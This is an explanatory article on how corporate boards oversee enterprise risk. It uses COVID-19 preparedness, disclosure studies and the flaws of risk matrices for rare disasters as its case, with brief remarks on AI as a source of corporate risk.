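# How corporate boards oversee rare, high-impact risks: what changed after COVID-19 and what it means for AI

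## What does a company's board do about risk?

Shareholders elect a board of directors to direct a company on their behalf. One of the board's jobs is risk oversight, which means checking that executives have a working process for finding and handling whatever could seriously damage the business, and that the risks the company takes are acceptable. Large companies usually organise this process as enterprise risk management (ERM), in which they identify, rank, treat and report all kinds of risk together instead of leaving each department to handle its own. The COVID-19 pandemic severely tested this process and the directors who oversee it. Boards now face similar questions about artificial intelligence, some because their companies use it and a few because their companies build it.

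### The board and management

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest US companies, allows a board to manage the business itself or to direct others who manage it. In any large company, the board has others manage the business. It appoints a chief executive, who works with the other senior executives (together, "management") to hire staff, sign contracts and run the company from day to day. The board approves the strategy and the largest transactions, and it can dismiss the chief executive. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, directors owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care in making these decisions.

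Most directors are outsiders who do the job part-time. Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index* (2025) covers the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In its figures for communication services, consumer goods and energy, the average board had 10 or 11 members, 9 or 10 of them independent of the company, and met six to nine times a year. Netflix's board met four times, while the board of ONEOK, a pipeline operator, met 30 times. Directors also attend committee meetings and do a good deal of reading, but an outside director still sees only a small part of what goes on at the company.

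What directors know about a factory, a supplier or a software system therefore comes mostly from management, the group they are supposed to be checking. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. But shareholders can sue directors who in bad faith set up no oversight system or ignore the one they have (a Caremark claim).

The weakness of this arrangement is that regular, numerical reports can still be wrong. In Tapestry Networks' *Risk oversight* (2013), a summary of discussions among audit committee members, one director recalled a board that had set limits on certain risks. Management supplied a chart every month and came to the board if a figure strayed too far. The director called this "false precision" because the process, though rigorous, had missed a key factor.

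### One risk, from the register to the boardroom

Companies differ in the details of ERM but follow much the same steps. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a cycle in which a company considers its circumstances and goals, identifies, analyses and prioritises its risks, then responds to them and monitors them. Suppose, for example, that a company makes dishwashers and buys every pump from a single factory.

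Someone first has to write the risk down with its cause and consequence, so that others can analyse it. The dishwasher maker might write that a fire closes the pump factory, assembly stops for three months and the company loses most of a season's sales. This goes into the risk register, the company's list of identified risks. "We might lose the pump supplier" would be too vague because it gives no cause or consequence. Quinn and colleagues reject "I'm worried about floods" as an entry for the same reason. The guide also recommends looking for risks that could strike together, such as the failure of both a website and a customer help desk. For the dishwasher maker, these might be the closure of the pump factory and of the port where its other parts arrive.

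Next comes the score. Many companies use words such as low, medium and high for likelihood and impact, and place each risk on a grid called a risk matrix. Where they have numbers, they can calculate an exposure:

exposure = probability of the event × loss if it happens

If the chance of a fire is 5% a year and the loss would be $40 million, the exposure is $2 million a year. The loss should include knock-on effects, such as penalties for late delivery and customers who never come back, because leaving them out makes the risk look smaller than it is. (A 50% chance of losing $4 million gives the same $2 million, which hints at why this kind of ranking copes badly with rare disasters.)

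The risk then needs an owner, a named person who is accountable for it. The guide's sample register assigns the risk of a security failure at an outside partner to someone in the procurement department, so the head of procurement would probably own the pump risk.

The owner's choice of response depends on the company's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it has decided to take. Appetite statements tend to be broad. For example, this company might tolerate short interruptions but not a lost season. A risk tolerance is narrower and easier to measure, such as a four-week limit on how long any assembly line may stand idle for lack of a part. A three-month stoppage is well outside that limit, so the owner cannot just accept the risk and monitor it. The other standard responses are to transfer the risk (buy insurance against the interruption), avoid it (stop making the models that need this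 pump) or mitigate it. Insurance would pay for some of the lost sales but would not bring back lost customers.

Say the owner decides to mitigate by approving a second pump supplier, at a cost of $600,000 a year. A fire would now stop assembly for three weeks and cost $10 million. The exposure falls from $2 million a year to $500,000, and the stoppage is within the tolerance. The register entry looks like this:

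| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Fire closes the only pump factory; assembly stops for three months |
| Likelihood | 5% a year |
| Impact | $40 million |
| Exposure | $2 million a year |
| Owner | Head of procurement |
| Response | Mitigate: approve a second supplier, $600,000 a year |
| Exposure after the response | $500,000 a year |
| Status | Open |

The next step is monitoring, because the figures go out of date. The owner picks a few key risk indicators, which are measurements that should change before the loss occurs. Examples are late deliveries from the pump factory or a fall in its credit rating.

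The last step is reporting, and the entry may well disappear here. The dishwasher division is one of several in its group, and each keeps a register. Risk staff at headquarters merge similar entries and put the scores on a common scale, since a risk that one division rates as high may be moderate for the group. They pass upward only what seems to matter at the next level. The directors receive a short list, often of about ten risks, where the pumps may still appear as part of a line about supply chains.

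An executive presents that list at the board meeting. Directors can ask why the company depended on one factory, or whether the second supplier has delivered a pump. They would have little reason to ask these questions if they saw only "supply chain: moderate, stable." They can also decide that the remaining risk is too high and approve more money to reduce it. Their decisions go back to managers as budgets and revised limits, and the cycle starts again.

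Much of the vocabulary of ERM comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body sponsored by five American accounting, finance and auditing associations. COSO published an ERM framework in 2004 to help organisations protect and increase their value. The revision, COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), has five components and 20 principles, the first of which is risk oversight by the board. Its main change was to make risk part of choosing a strategy, because many companies had considered only the risks to a strategy they had already chosen. *COSO From Cube to Helix*, published by Financial Executives International, one of the sponsors, presents this as a move from preserving value to helping create it. COSO also corrects some misconceptions, among them that ERM is a department, a checklist or a list of risks. Under the framework, management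 is responsible for managing risk, and the board reviews and challenges management's proposals, including the risk appetite, before agreeing to them.

### Committees, risk officers and auditors

The full board can oversee risk, or it can give the job to a committee of its members. In the United States, the default is the audit committee, which mainly oversees the company's accounts and its outside auditor. This default comes from a New York Stock Exchange rule, described in the law firm WilmerHale's note *Bar Group Asks NYSE to Revise Risk Oversight Rule*. The rule requires the audit committee to discuss the company's policies on risk assessment and risk management, while management remains responsible for assessing and managing the risks. In *City Bar Proposes Revisions to NYSE Risk Management Rules*, the New York City Bar Association argued that the duty should belong to the full board,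 which could then delegate it in whatever way suited the company and its industry.

The objection has some force. Skill in reading accounts is not much help in judging a chemical plant or a virus, and audit committees already have plenty to do. A separate risk committee has more time and can recruit directors with other backgrounds, though the rest of the board may then feel that risk is someone else's responsibility. In autumn 2019, before the pandemic, 83% of the public companies surveyed for *The State of Risk Oversight* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2020) had delegated risk oversight to a committee, typically the audit committee unless the company was a financial firm with a risk committee. Boards also add other committees when their business calls for them. *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) notes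 that science and technology committees have appeared, partly in response to AI.

The chief risk officer (CRO) is the executive who runs the risk process. The CRO sets the common scales, collects the registers, questions the scores and prepares the report for the board. The pump risk still belongs to procurement, not the CRO. Many companies also have a risk committee made up of executives, which outsiders easily confuse with the board committee of the same name.

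The usual way to describe this division of work is the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. Journal of Accountancy's *3 lines of defense model for risk management gets major update* summarises the older version, the "three lines of defense", as management control, risk monitoring and independent assurance. The IIA (2020) revised the model to clarify the board's role and to present risk management as a way to reach goals as well as a defence. The staff who make and sell the product, along with support functions such as human resources, form the first line and manage the risks of their own work. The second line consists of specialists in risk, compliance or security, who advise and challenge the first. Internal audit, the third line, tests whether the controls and the risk process work.

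For a board that depends on management for its information, the important difference between these groups is whom they answer to. A CRO may report directly to the board, as regulators of financial firms often require, but the IIA still regards second-line staff as part of management and never fully independent of it. The head of internal audit answers to the board, which hires and fires that person and can meet with them without executives present. Internal audit could visit the second pump supplier to find out whether it can deliver, but an auditor who tests the entries on a register is less certain to notice that one is missing.

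### Exposed to a risk, or the source of it

The dishwasher company is exposed to the risk of a fire at the pump factory, which would start elsewhere but harm the company. If a faulty dishwasher set fire to a customer's kitchen, the company would be the source of the risk, and outsiders would suffer first. Some of the harm would come back to the company through lawsuits, recalls and lost sales. The rest would be an externality, a cost that other people bear.

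ERM was built mainly for the first situation. O'Reilly's *The Role of the Board of Directors and Senior Management*, a textbook chapter, attributes its spread to two decades of external shocks, including terrorism and the financial crisis of 2008–2009. The method also focuses on harm to the company. Under COSO's principles, companies look for risks that affect their strategy and business objectives. The sample register from Quinn and colleagues has columns for financial, reputational and mission impact, but none for injuries to customers. The lowest-priority of its ten entries is a flaw in product quality, whose stated consequences are "reputational damage and reduced sales".

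A fictional register in a cybersecurity guide is weak evidence of what companies do, and the same guide defines cybersecurity risk broadly enough to include harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation. ERM also covers some harm to outsiders. If a company expects to pay for damage it causes, it can count that damage as a financial impact and handle it through the ordinary process. This works tolerably well for kitchen fires, where the victim can identify the manufacturer and the manufacturer can afford to pay. It works badly when nobody can trace the harm to its source, or when the harm costs more than everything the company owns, because the company cannot lose more than that.

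The same firm can be both exposed to a risk and a source of it. In early 2020, the virus could bankrupt a cruise line, and the line's ships could also spread the virus among passengers. With AI, these are often different companies. A retailer that runs its warehouses on a purchased model is mainly exposed to the model's failures, while the model's developer may harm people who have never dealt with it.

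### Peregrine's predictions

In April 2020, the corporate lawyer Michael Peregrine published *The Pandemic's Impact on Board Oversight of Enterprise Risk* on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. He suggested that the board's risk committee could become more important, "potentially putting it on a par with the audit committee". Many boards already had such committees, and the pandemic simultaneously affected nearly every category of risk a typical company lists. He also expected shareholders and others to ask why boards had not prepared, at a time when Delaware courts seemed to be growing stricter. Boards would have to decide whether risk needed its own committee, who should sit on it and how often it should meet.

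He also predicted that "maintaining the status quo" on oversight "may itself create risk", for the company and for directors personally. He cited a survey by the research firm Gartner as evidence that boards were less well informed than people assumed. In late March 2020, only 4% of the more than 900 audit and risk leaders surveyed gave updating the board as their main focus. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents were asked about their top priority in a month of emergency, and someone busy keeping the business open may still have been briefing directors every week.

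Peregrine advises boards for a living and hedged both predictions with "may", but they are definite enough to test. Parity with the audit committee would be a large step for risk committees, which are generally optional outside finance. The risk-management writer H. Felix Kloman noted that the New York Stock Exchange has required listed companies to have an audit committee since 1978. Audit committee members also tend to receive the highest committee fees, according to Spencer Stuart. If Peregrine was right, many more boards should have had a risk committee after 2020, and those committees should have had real authority. The prediction about the status quo is harder to test because it requires comparing companies that changed their oversight with companies that did not, both on how they came through later shocks and on whether their directors ended up in court.

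## Did boards see a pandemic coming?

Peregrine expected shareholders to ask why boards had not prepared. Whether that complaint is fair depends on what directors could have known before 2020 and what they had done about it. There is a fair amount of evidence on both, because US companies describe their risks to investors every year and several surveys asked directors about their readiness shortly before or during the spread of the virus.

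### Warnings before the outbreak

Public warnings about pandemics existed before COVID-19, and some were addressed to companies. *Outbreak Readiness and Business Impact*, a white paper published in January 2019 by the World Economic Forum and the Harvard Global Health Institute, said that businesses rarely emphasised infectious disease when they considered their risks and should no longer ignore it (Sands and colleagues, 2019). The World Economic Forum (2019) estimated that pandemics cost an average of $570 billion a year, or 0.7% of world output. That figure includes a value for lost years of life, which companies would not record in their accounts. An earlier estimate, for influenza alone, was about $60 billion. The researchers also offered a prototype dashboard that companies could use to estimate their own costs.

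In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned in *A World at Risk* (2019) of a "very real threat" of a respiratory pandemic that would kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world's economy. Its seven recommendations were for governments, donors and international bodies, so a company director could easily have missed them. Event 201, a pandemic exercise, took place a month later. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) and its partners then called for much closer cooperation between governments and businesses.

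In a survey of nearly 13,000 business leaders in over 130 countries, which the World Economic Forum (2019) released in October 2019, fiscal crises ranked as the top risk. The spread of infectious diseases ranked last, according to Marsh McLennan's *Regional Risks for Doing Business* (2020), but rose to second a year later. It had already appeared among the ten risks with the greatest impact in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2019* (2019), whose respondents considered damage to the world rather than to their own businesses.

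Risk specialists were no more concerned. The insurer Allianz (2020) asked 2,718 of them to pick the most important business risks, and health issues such as a pandemic came last of 17 named risks, with 3%. Each respondent could choose only three risks per industry, so a pandemic may have been fourth or tenth on many of their lists. In a 2019 survey by the insurance broker Aon (2021), pandemic risk ranked 60th out of 69.

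### What companies told investors

US public companies file an annual report, the Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and most must include a section on risk factors. Investors can sue over a material risk that a company leaves out, so managers have good reason to list many risks.

Of 2,427 filings from 2018, only 509 (21%) used any of 18 terms such as "pandemic", "epidemic", "SARS" or "infectious disease" in their section on risks, and 12.6% used the word "pandemic" itself. The sample leaves out health care and drug companies, which write about disease as part of their ordinary business. Some companies left out disease even though they described their risks at length. Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, a retailer, wrote 11,844 words about its risks without using any of the 18 terms. Southwest Airlines listed fires, floods, earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes, terrorism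 and computer viruses, but not disease.

However, a mention of a pandemic may not mean much, because a lawyer can add the word to a list in seconds. A better test is whether warnings were more common in the industries whose shares later fell most. Across industries, the correlation between the percentage of companies that used at least one of the terms and the average stock return from 3 February to 23 March 2020, when the average US company lost 37.8% of its value, was +0.137. If managers had understood which industries were exposed, the correlation would have been negative, because the industries with the most warnings would have had the worst returns.

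The oil and food industries show how this happened. Fewer than 6% of oil companies used any of the terms, and oil shares fell by nearly 60%, the worst result of any industry. Among food companies, 68% used at least one term, and their shares held up better than those of almost every other industry. An investor who treated the terms as a warning would therefore have sold food shares and kept oil shares.

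The relationship is positive but weak. With around 45 industries, a correlation this small could easily arise by chance, and it accounts for less than 2% of the differences in returns (0.137² ≈ 0.019). The warnings therefore seem to have contained almost no information about which industries would suffer. Other factors also complicate both examples. Saudi Arabia and Russia began a price war in March 2020, which would have hurt oil companies in any case. Food companies have their own reasons to write about "avian flu" and "health concerns" that have little to do with a general shutdown. Not every exposed industry was silent, since 75% of companies in restaurants, hotels and motels used at least one of the terms.

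MacDonald, Endres-Dighe and colleagues (2021) found a higher figure in a different group of companies. In *Majority of Fortune 500 Companies in 2018 Did Not Recognize Risk*, they searched the risk factors of 463 companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, for "pandemic", "epidemic" and "outbreak", and checked by hand that each mention concerned disease. A third of the companies mentioned a pandemic.

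| Sector | Companies | Mentioned "pandemic" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, beverages and tobacco | 23 | 15 | 65% |
| Hotels, restaurants and leisure | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Financials | 69 | 37 | 54% |
| Health care | 35 | 16 | 46% |
| Retailing | 44 | 15 | 34% |
| Transportation | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| Energy | 58 | 11 | 19% |
| Motor vehicles and parts | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| All 21 sectors | 463 | 154 | 33% |

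The word "pandemic" appeared in the filings of 33% of the Fortune 500 companies, against 12.6% of the larger sample. Excluding health care companies, as the larger sample did, lowers the Fortune 500 figure only to 32%. Excluding financial companies as well lowers it to 28%. Most of the gap probably comes from company size. MacDonald and colleagues found that companies with higher revenue tended to mention disease more often, and a very large company is likely to have more suppliers abroad and more lawyers to identify risks.

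None of the carmakers or parts suppliers used any of the three words, even though they are large companies. They buy parts from all over the world. In early 2020, Hyundai had to stop production in South Korea because it ran short of parts from China.

### Exposures without the virus

Evidence on individual companies reflects better on managers than the industry averages do. KLU's *COVID-19 Paper* describes research by Keno Theile, Kai Hoberg and Alexander Himme on more than 3,400 annual reports filed in 2019, of which 19% warned of a pandemic. In the first half of 2020, the shares of companies that had given a warning fell further than others on bad news, such as the travel ban in mid-March, and gained more on good news, such as the US government's $2 trillion stimulus. *Are Disclosures of Pandemics as a Source of Risk Informative?* (Theile, Hoberg and Singhal, 2021), a later study of 792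 companies that had disclosed the risk, estimated that COVID-19 raised the volatility of the typical company's shares by 6% to 10%. Investors, at least, seem to have considered the companies that warned of a pandemic more exposed to one.

*Firm-Level Risk Exposures and Stock Returns in the Wake of COVID-19* (Davis, Hansen and Seminario-Amez, 2020) provides the strongest evidence in managers' favour. The researchers used risk factors that companies had filed between 2010 and July 2016 to explain how 2,155 stocks moved on the most turbulent days of February and March 2020. They first removed the part of each stock's movement that followed the market. On days when bad pandemic news drove the market, a machine-learning model of these filings accounted for about half of the remaining differences between companies. Companies that had written a lot about travel, aircraft production, traditional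 shops or energy supply did badly, and those that had written about e-commerce or web services did well.

Many companies had therefore disclosed a vulnerability without describing the event that would expose it. An airline, for example, told investors that it depended on people's willingness to fly. This does not amount to foresight, because the model learned which words mattered from 2020 share prices, which a director reading the same filings in 2016 would not have had. Using hand-collected data, Schoenfeld (2020) concluded in *The Invisible Risk* that managers had systematically underestimated their exposure to pandemics. The two findings are compatible, since a company can say that it depends on travel and still badly underestimate the chance that travel will stop.

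### Confidence and readiness

Surveys give more direct evidence about directors than filings do, because managers and their lawyers write the filings. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Boards Are Coping With Covid-19* reports on a survey that the business school INSEAD ran with the magazine Board Agenda and the audit firm Mazars. The respondents were more than 300 chief executives, finance chiefs, board chairs and other directors across Europe. Between January and March 2020, 70% of them considered their boards skilled enough to handle all the risks in their sector, and 63% said they fully understood their organisation's risk profile.

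They were much less sure about some specific risks. While 91% thought the board knew enough about finance and 88% about regulatory compliance, only 47% thought it knew enough about business disruption and 38% about cyber risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 23% believed their board could handle every risk in its sector but did not think it knew enough about business disruption, which was about to become the main risk. Just over half said the board routinely received all the information it needed, and about a quarter said it definitely did not.

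The organisers went back to respondents in April and May. Only 55% said their organisations had been prepared for a pandemic, according to Board Agenda, yet 96% said their controls and processes had performed well. Many companies may have coped better than they could have expected, but respondents were judging their own work a few weeks into the crisis, and 43% also saw the virus as a fundamental threat to their organisation.

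Before the outbreak, the consulting and accounting firm EY surveyed 500 directors and chief executives around the world. Only 40% of boards thought ERM was effective for atypical and emerging risks, and only 21% thought their organisation was very prepared to respond to a damaging event. As in Europe, directors rated themselves more highly than they rated their companies' systems. Klemash, Lee and Brachio, in *Board Members Preparedness for Major Risk Event Like COVID-19*, report that 64% considered the board's mix of skills adequate for overseeing risk. Financial companies were more confident, with 80% of their directors feeling very or nearly very prepared, according to StrategicRISK's *Just a fifth surveyed before pandemic said firms were 'very prepared'*.

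EY asked directors which risks would matter over the next 12 months, and the leading answers were a weak economy, cyber attacks and the pace of technological change. Its figures therefore do not show that directors had considered a pandemic and judged their companies unprepared for one. Klemash and colleagues suggest that the short period may explain why climate change came last, and it would also make directors less likely to name any disaster that is unlikely in a given year. EY, like Aon, sells advice on risk, so it has a commercial interest in finding that clients are unready. Still, four out of five directors would not call their organisation very prepared, and they gave that answer before the pandemic, so they were not excusing how their companies had handled it.

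The Gartner survey that Peregrine cited on the CLS Blue Sky Blog covers what happened after the virus arrived, so it doesn't show whether anyone saw the pandemic coming. Besides the 4% who put updating the board first, 21% put carrying out the audit plan first, which is a strange priority in an emergency unless they had already rewritten the plan to deal with it. The survey is consistent with the European directors' complaints about missing information.

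### Was it negligence?

In everyday use, negligence means failing to take the care that a sensible person would take in the same position. Directors' legal liability requires much more. Boards can be accused of negligence in the everyday sense because experts had published warnings, the potential loss was enormous, and most companies neither mentioned the risk nor, by their own account, felt very ready for a major shock.

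Boards did not need hindsight to plan for a pandemic. Nobody in 2019 could have told them that a coronavirus would close their offices the following March, but they could have estimated how likely a pandemic was. Sands and colleagues wrote that catastrophic outbreaks might occur only every few decades. If that means once in 30 years, the chance is about 3% in any one year and 29% over ten years. The dishwasher company's pump fire, at 5% a year, is not much more likely, yet the company put it on the register and added a second supplier.

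Boards can more reasonably say that they did not foresee how severe the pandemic would be. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 killed about 12,500 Americans and did not shut the country's shops, so a director who remembered it could reasonably have expected the next one to increase absenteeism and do little other damage. But it was already known how a worse outbreak would hurt the economy. The World Economic Forum had already cited a World Bank estimate that only 39% of the economic losses come from effects on infected people, and that most of the rest comes from healthy people who change their behaviour to avoid infection. The scale of the government shutdowns was harder to foresee.

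A second defence is that companies ignored many other disasters too, and critics have picked the one that happened. Aon's list had 69 risks on it, and part-time directors cannot study them all. The Forum's list of high-impact risks also included weapons of mass destruction and water crises, which few would now blame a retailer for leaving out. Showing that boards neglected pandemics in particular would require comparing how often companies mentioned other dangers of similar likelihood and size. MacDonald and colleagues did not look at natural or man-made disasters, and the search of 2,427 filings covered only disease. Southwest's list suggests that companies readily included familiar disasters, but it is only one filing. Even if boards did overlook most rare disasters, that hardly excuses them, because it means their failure was wider than the critics say.

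The objection I would take most seriously concerns the evidence itself.

 

Disclosure is a poor measure of preparation, because a company can have a good pandemic plan without telling investors, or mention pandemics every year without having a plan. In late 2020, Aon asked more than 500 organisations what they had in place before the outbreak. Only 31% of those in North America said they had a pandemic plan, though this is more than the 21% of US filings that mentioned disease at all. The samples differ, and respondents may have remembered more planning than there was, but the share of companies that had prepared may well have been higher than the filings suggest.

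On this evidence, the charge is fair against companies that plainly depended on crowds, travel or parts from a single region and had neither thought about disease nor planned for a long interruption. It is much weaker against a software company whose staff could work from home. The filings alone do not show how many companies belong in each group.

### Not named, boilerplate, no action

A company can be unprepared for a risk in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. It may not name the risk at all, may name it only in boilerplate, or may name it and do nothing about it.

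Roughly four in five companies did not name pandemic risk in their filings, which was the most common failure there. How many overlooked it internally is less clear. In Aon's survey, 82% said that a pandemic or other major health crisis had not been among the top ten risks on their register, but it could have been lower on the register, outside the short list that directors see. Diane Smith-Gander, a director of the Australian companies AGL Energy and Wesfarmers, told EY that few people had a pandemic on their risk matrix because the probability was so low. That omission is partly a fault of the scoring method. Experience seems to have influenced companies more than expert warnings did. In Asia and the Pacific, where many companies had been through SARS, 52% had a pandemic plan, and the four US filings from 2018 with the most disease terms all came from companies whose main market was in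 Asia.

In the 2018 sample, the insurer CNO Financial Group used the word "pandemic" more than any other company, but its disclosure was boilerplate, meaning standard wording that would suit almost any company. Its two paragraphs on the subject, under a heading about natural and man-made disasters, acknowledged that a pandemic could happen but gave no other specifics. Keyword counts don't distinguish this kind of disclosure from a specific one, and counts of companies that disclose AI risks have the same problem.

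Failing to act is the hardest of the three to see from outside, and probably the most serious, since a company that has named a risk can't claim it didn't know about it. Smith-Gander said that boards' tolerance of missed deadlines on business continuity and disaster recovery plans "has gone to zero", which implies that they used to tolerate some. EY also thought that boards may have discussed these plans only in passing. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board had criticized a similar habit in governments, a "cycle of panic and neglect" in which they prepare during an outbreak and lose interest once it is over. None of these studies compared companies' filings with their plans, so it is unclear how many of the 509 companies that mentioned disease had done anything about it.

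## Why do standard risk rankings miss rare disasters?

Smith-Gander said that so few companies had a pandemic on their risk matrix because its probability was low. Exposure also depends on the size of the loss, so a low probability alone should not keep a very large loss off the list. It often does, because of how companies turn probabilities and losses into scores.

### Two risks at an invented company

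A hypothetical company has $600 million of equity, meaning what it owns minus what it owes. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiplies the two scores. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance of less than 5% a year, and an impact score of 5 means any loss above $400 million. Risk A is a breakdown at the main plant, and Risk B is a pandemic that closes most of the company's sites for months.

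| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any one year | 50% | 1.5% |
| Loss if it happens | $10 million | $800 million |
| Score | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Expected annual loss | $5 million | $12 million |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | 99.9% | 14% |

The matrix ranks A first, although B's expected loss is more than twice as large. B's loss is 80 times A's, but its impact score is only two and a half times as high. The likelihood scores shrink the gap between the two risks as well, but by much less: A is 33 times as likely and scores four times as high. (Adding the scores instead of multiplying them would produce a tie, at 6 each.)

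A risk with the lowest likelihood score can never score more than 5 out of 25. Even if B's loss were $8 billion, it would still score 5 and rank below a minor risk that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact. Directors who see only the ten highest scores will probably never see B.

Annual figures also make B look more remote than it is. If its chance stays at 1.5% a year and one year does not affect the next, the chance that it happens at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14%.

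Even the expected loss makes B look safer than it is. In any year, B costs the company either nothing or $800 million, which is $200 million more than its equity. The average of $12 million a year misleadingly suggests a loss the company could pay out of profits. The company can afford a breakdown every other year indefinitely, but B would bankrupt it unless someone put in new money, leaving it no later profits with which to recover.

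### The case against the matrix, and for it

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analyzed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Many of the other pairs get the same rating even though one risk is far larger, which Cox calls range compression. For example, an $800 million loss and an $8 billion loss could get the same score.

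Cox found that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that frequent risks are small and large ones are rare. In such cases, it can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Suppose a matrix divides likelihood at 50% a year and loss at $50 million, and rates a risk as low if it is below both lines and as medium if it is above one of them. A 37.5% chance of losing $37.5 million rates as low, with an expected loss of about $14 million. A 15% chance of losing $60 million rates as medium, with an expected loss of $9 million. If every risk on the register lies on the straight line between these two, any risk rated medium has a smaller expected loss than any risk rated low, so a coin toss would rank them better than the matrix does.

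Frequency and severity are probably negatively correlated in most companies' risk registers, since a business that often suffered huge losses would not last long. But in this example the matrix overrates the rarer risk, whereas it underrated Risk B. Cox's mathematics therefore shows that matrices are unreliable, but not that they always neglect rare disasters. That neglect comes from multiplying scores that have a maximum.

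Cox also points out that scoring an uncertain consequence requires judgment, so two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk. For a pandemic, one manager might score a typical outbreak while another scores the worst imaginable. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives more examples of illogical rankings, including one adapted from Cox about fuel leaks rated under a US military standard.

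Yet nearly everyone still uses these grids, and their defenders have sensible reasons. The risk practitioner Talbot (2018) argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, makes priorities somewhat more consistent and prompts a discussion that is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". Talbot accepts most of Cox's findings but compares them to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, from which you learn little about how people take the drug. In a workshop, someone who knows the business can object that a score looks absurd. Cox also recommends using matrices cautiously rather than abandoning them.

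A risk grid can rank a pandemic high. Insurance Thought Leadership's *COVID-19 Is No Black Swan* notes that the United Kingdom's National Risk Register had rated pandemic influenza high on both likelihood and impact. But a government can design its scales for national emergencies, while a company's likelihood scale must also cover machine breakdowns that happen every other year.

Talbot's defense works best for the ordinary risks that make up most of a register, and better for the people in the workshop than for the board. On the grid, Risk B sits alone in the corner for rare and ruinous events, where anyone can see it and ask about it. Once staff convert the grid into a ranked list, Risk B no longer stands apart, and the board misses the discussion that was supposed to make up for the bad arithmetic.

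### How often pandemics happen

B's 1.5% is invented, but it is close to some estimates for real pandemics. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, stopping there mainly because vaccines and treatments ended many later epidemics early. For the 182 with good records, they calculated intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They then combined the distribution of intensities with the number of epidemics that started each year from 2000 to 2019. On this basis, an epidemic at least as intense as COVID-19 should occur about once in 129 years, a 0.8% chance each year, and one at least as intense as the 1918 influenza about once in 880 years.

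People often quote higher risks from the same research. Marani and colleagues originally estimated an interval of 59 years between epidemics like COVID-19, with a 95% confidence interval of 55 to 64 years. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) more than doubled that estimate, putting it far outside the original range. A narrow confidence interval can mislead because it covers the uncertainty that researchers modelled, but not their mistakes. The most quoted figure is the chance, over a lifetime of 100 years, of living through an extreme pandemic, defined as one eight times as intense as COVID-19, as the virus might have been without countermeasures. The correction lowered this chance from 38% to 17%, although 38% still appears in the corrected article's summary box.

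*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a chapter by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues in a World Bank volume, gives a higher estimate. Their model simulated the next year 100,000 times, with influenza and coronaviruses jumping from animals to people and spreading through travel, and it included the government and medical response. A pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 began in 2% to 3% of the simulations.

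| Estimate for a pandemic like COVID-19 | Chance a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues, as first published | 1.7% | 16% |
| Marani and colleagues, corrected | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| Madhav and colleagues | 2–3% | 18–26% |

The gap arises partly because Marani and colleagues measured deaths per year, while Madhav and colleagues measured total deaths. Madhav and colleagues' simulations also reflect modern travel, whereas the historical record Marani and colleagues used ends in 1945. It is also unclear how many deaths "like COVID-19" means. Madhav and colleagues cite 6.5 million reported deaths by the end of 2022, but in their tables a 2% to 3% annual chance corresponds to roughly 20 to 35 million deaths, so they presumably allowed for unreported deaths. They also warn against treating any of their figures as very precise.

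In *Coronavirus*, the economist John Kay (2020) published extracts from the book *Radical Uncertainty*, which argues that giving catastrophic pandemics a probability misleads people and that "we can talk only in terms of stories". On this view, medicine and society change too much for past outbreaks to show the odds of future ones the way past rolls of a die show its odds. The size of the correction and the spread in the table support Kay's doubts about precise estimates. But the extracts also say that we must expect an epidemic from a virus that does not yet exist, which is a rough judgment of likelihood. A board needs little more than that, because a ten-year chance of either 7.5% or 26% is too high to ignore if the loss would bankrupt the company.

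The matrix does not record this information anyway, because all of the annual estimates fall below 5% and the invented company would score each of them as 1.

### Heavy tails

The severity of the next pandemic is harder to estimate than its timing. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The average is much higher because a few epidemics caused most of the deaths, and the Black Death alone caused nearly two-fifths of them. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed.

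In Cirillo and Taleb's model, the chance of a death toll of at least x falls as x grows, according to a power law:

P(deaths ≥ x) ∝ x^(−1/ξ)

The larger the tail parameter ξ, the more slowly the chance of an epidemic falls as the death toll rises. One estimate puts ξ at 1.62, which means that about a quarter of the large epidemics that exceed a given death toll would also exceed ten times that toll. By contrast, it is practically impossible for a person to be twice the average height.

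When ξ is 1 or more, the distribution has no finite average. The average never settles on one value as a researcher adds epidemics to the list, because eventually a new one is large enough to shift it substantially. In reality, a disease can't kill more people than exist. After adjusting for that limit, Cirillo and Taleb estimate the true average at about 7 million deaths, well above the recorded average of 4.9 million.

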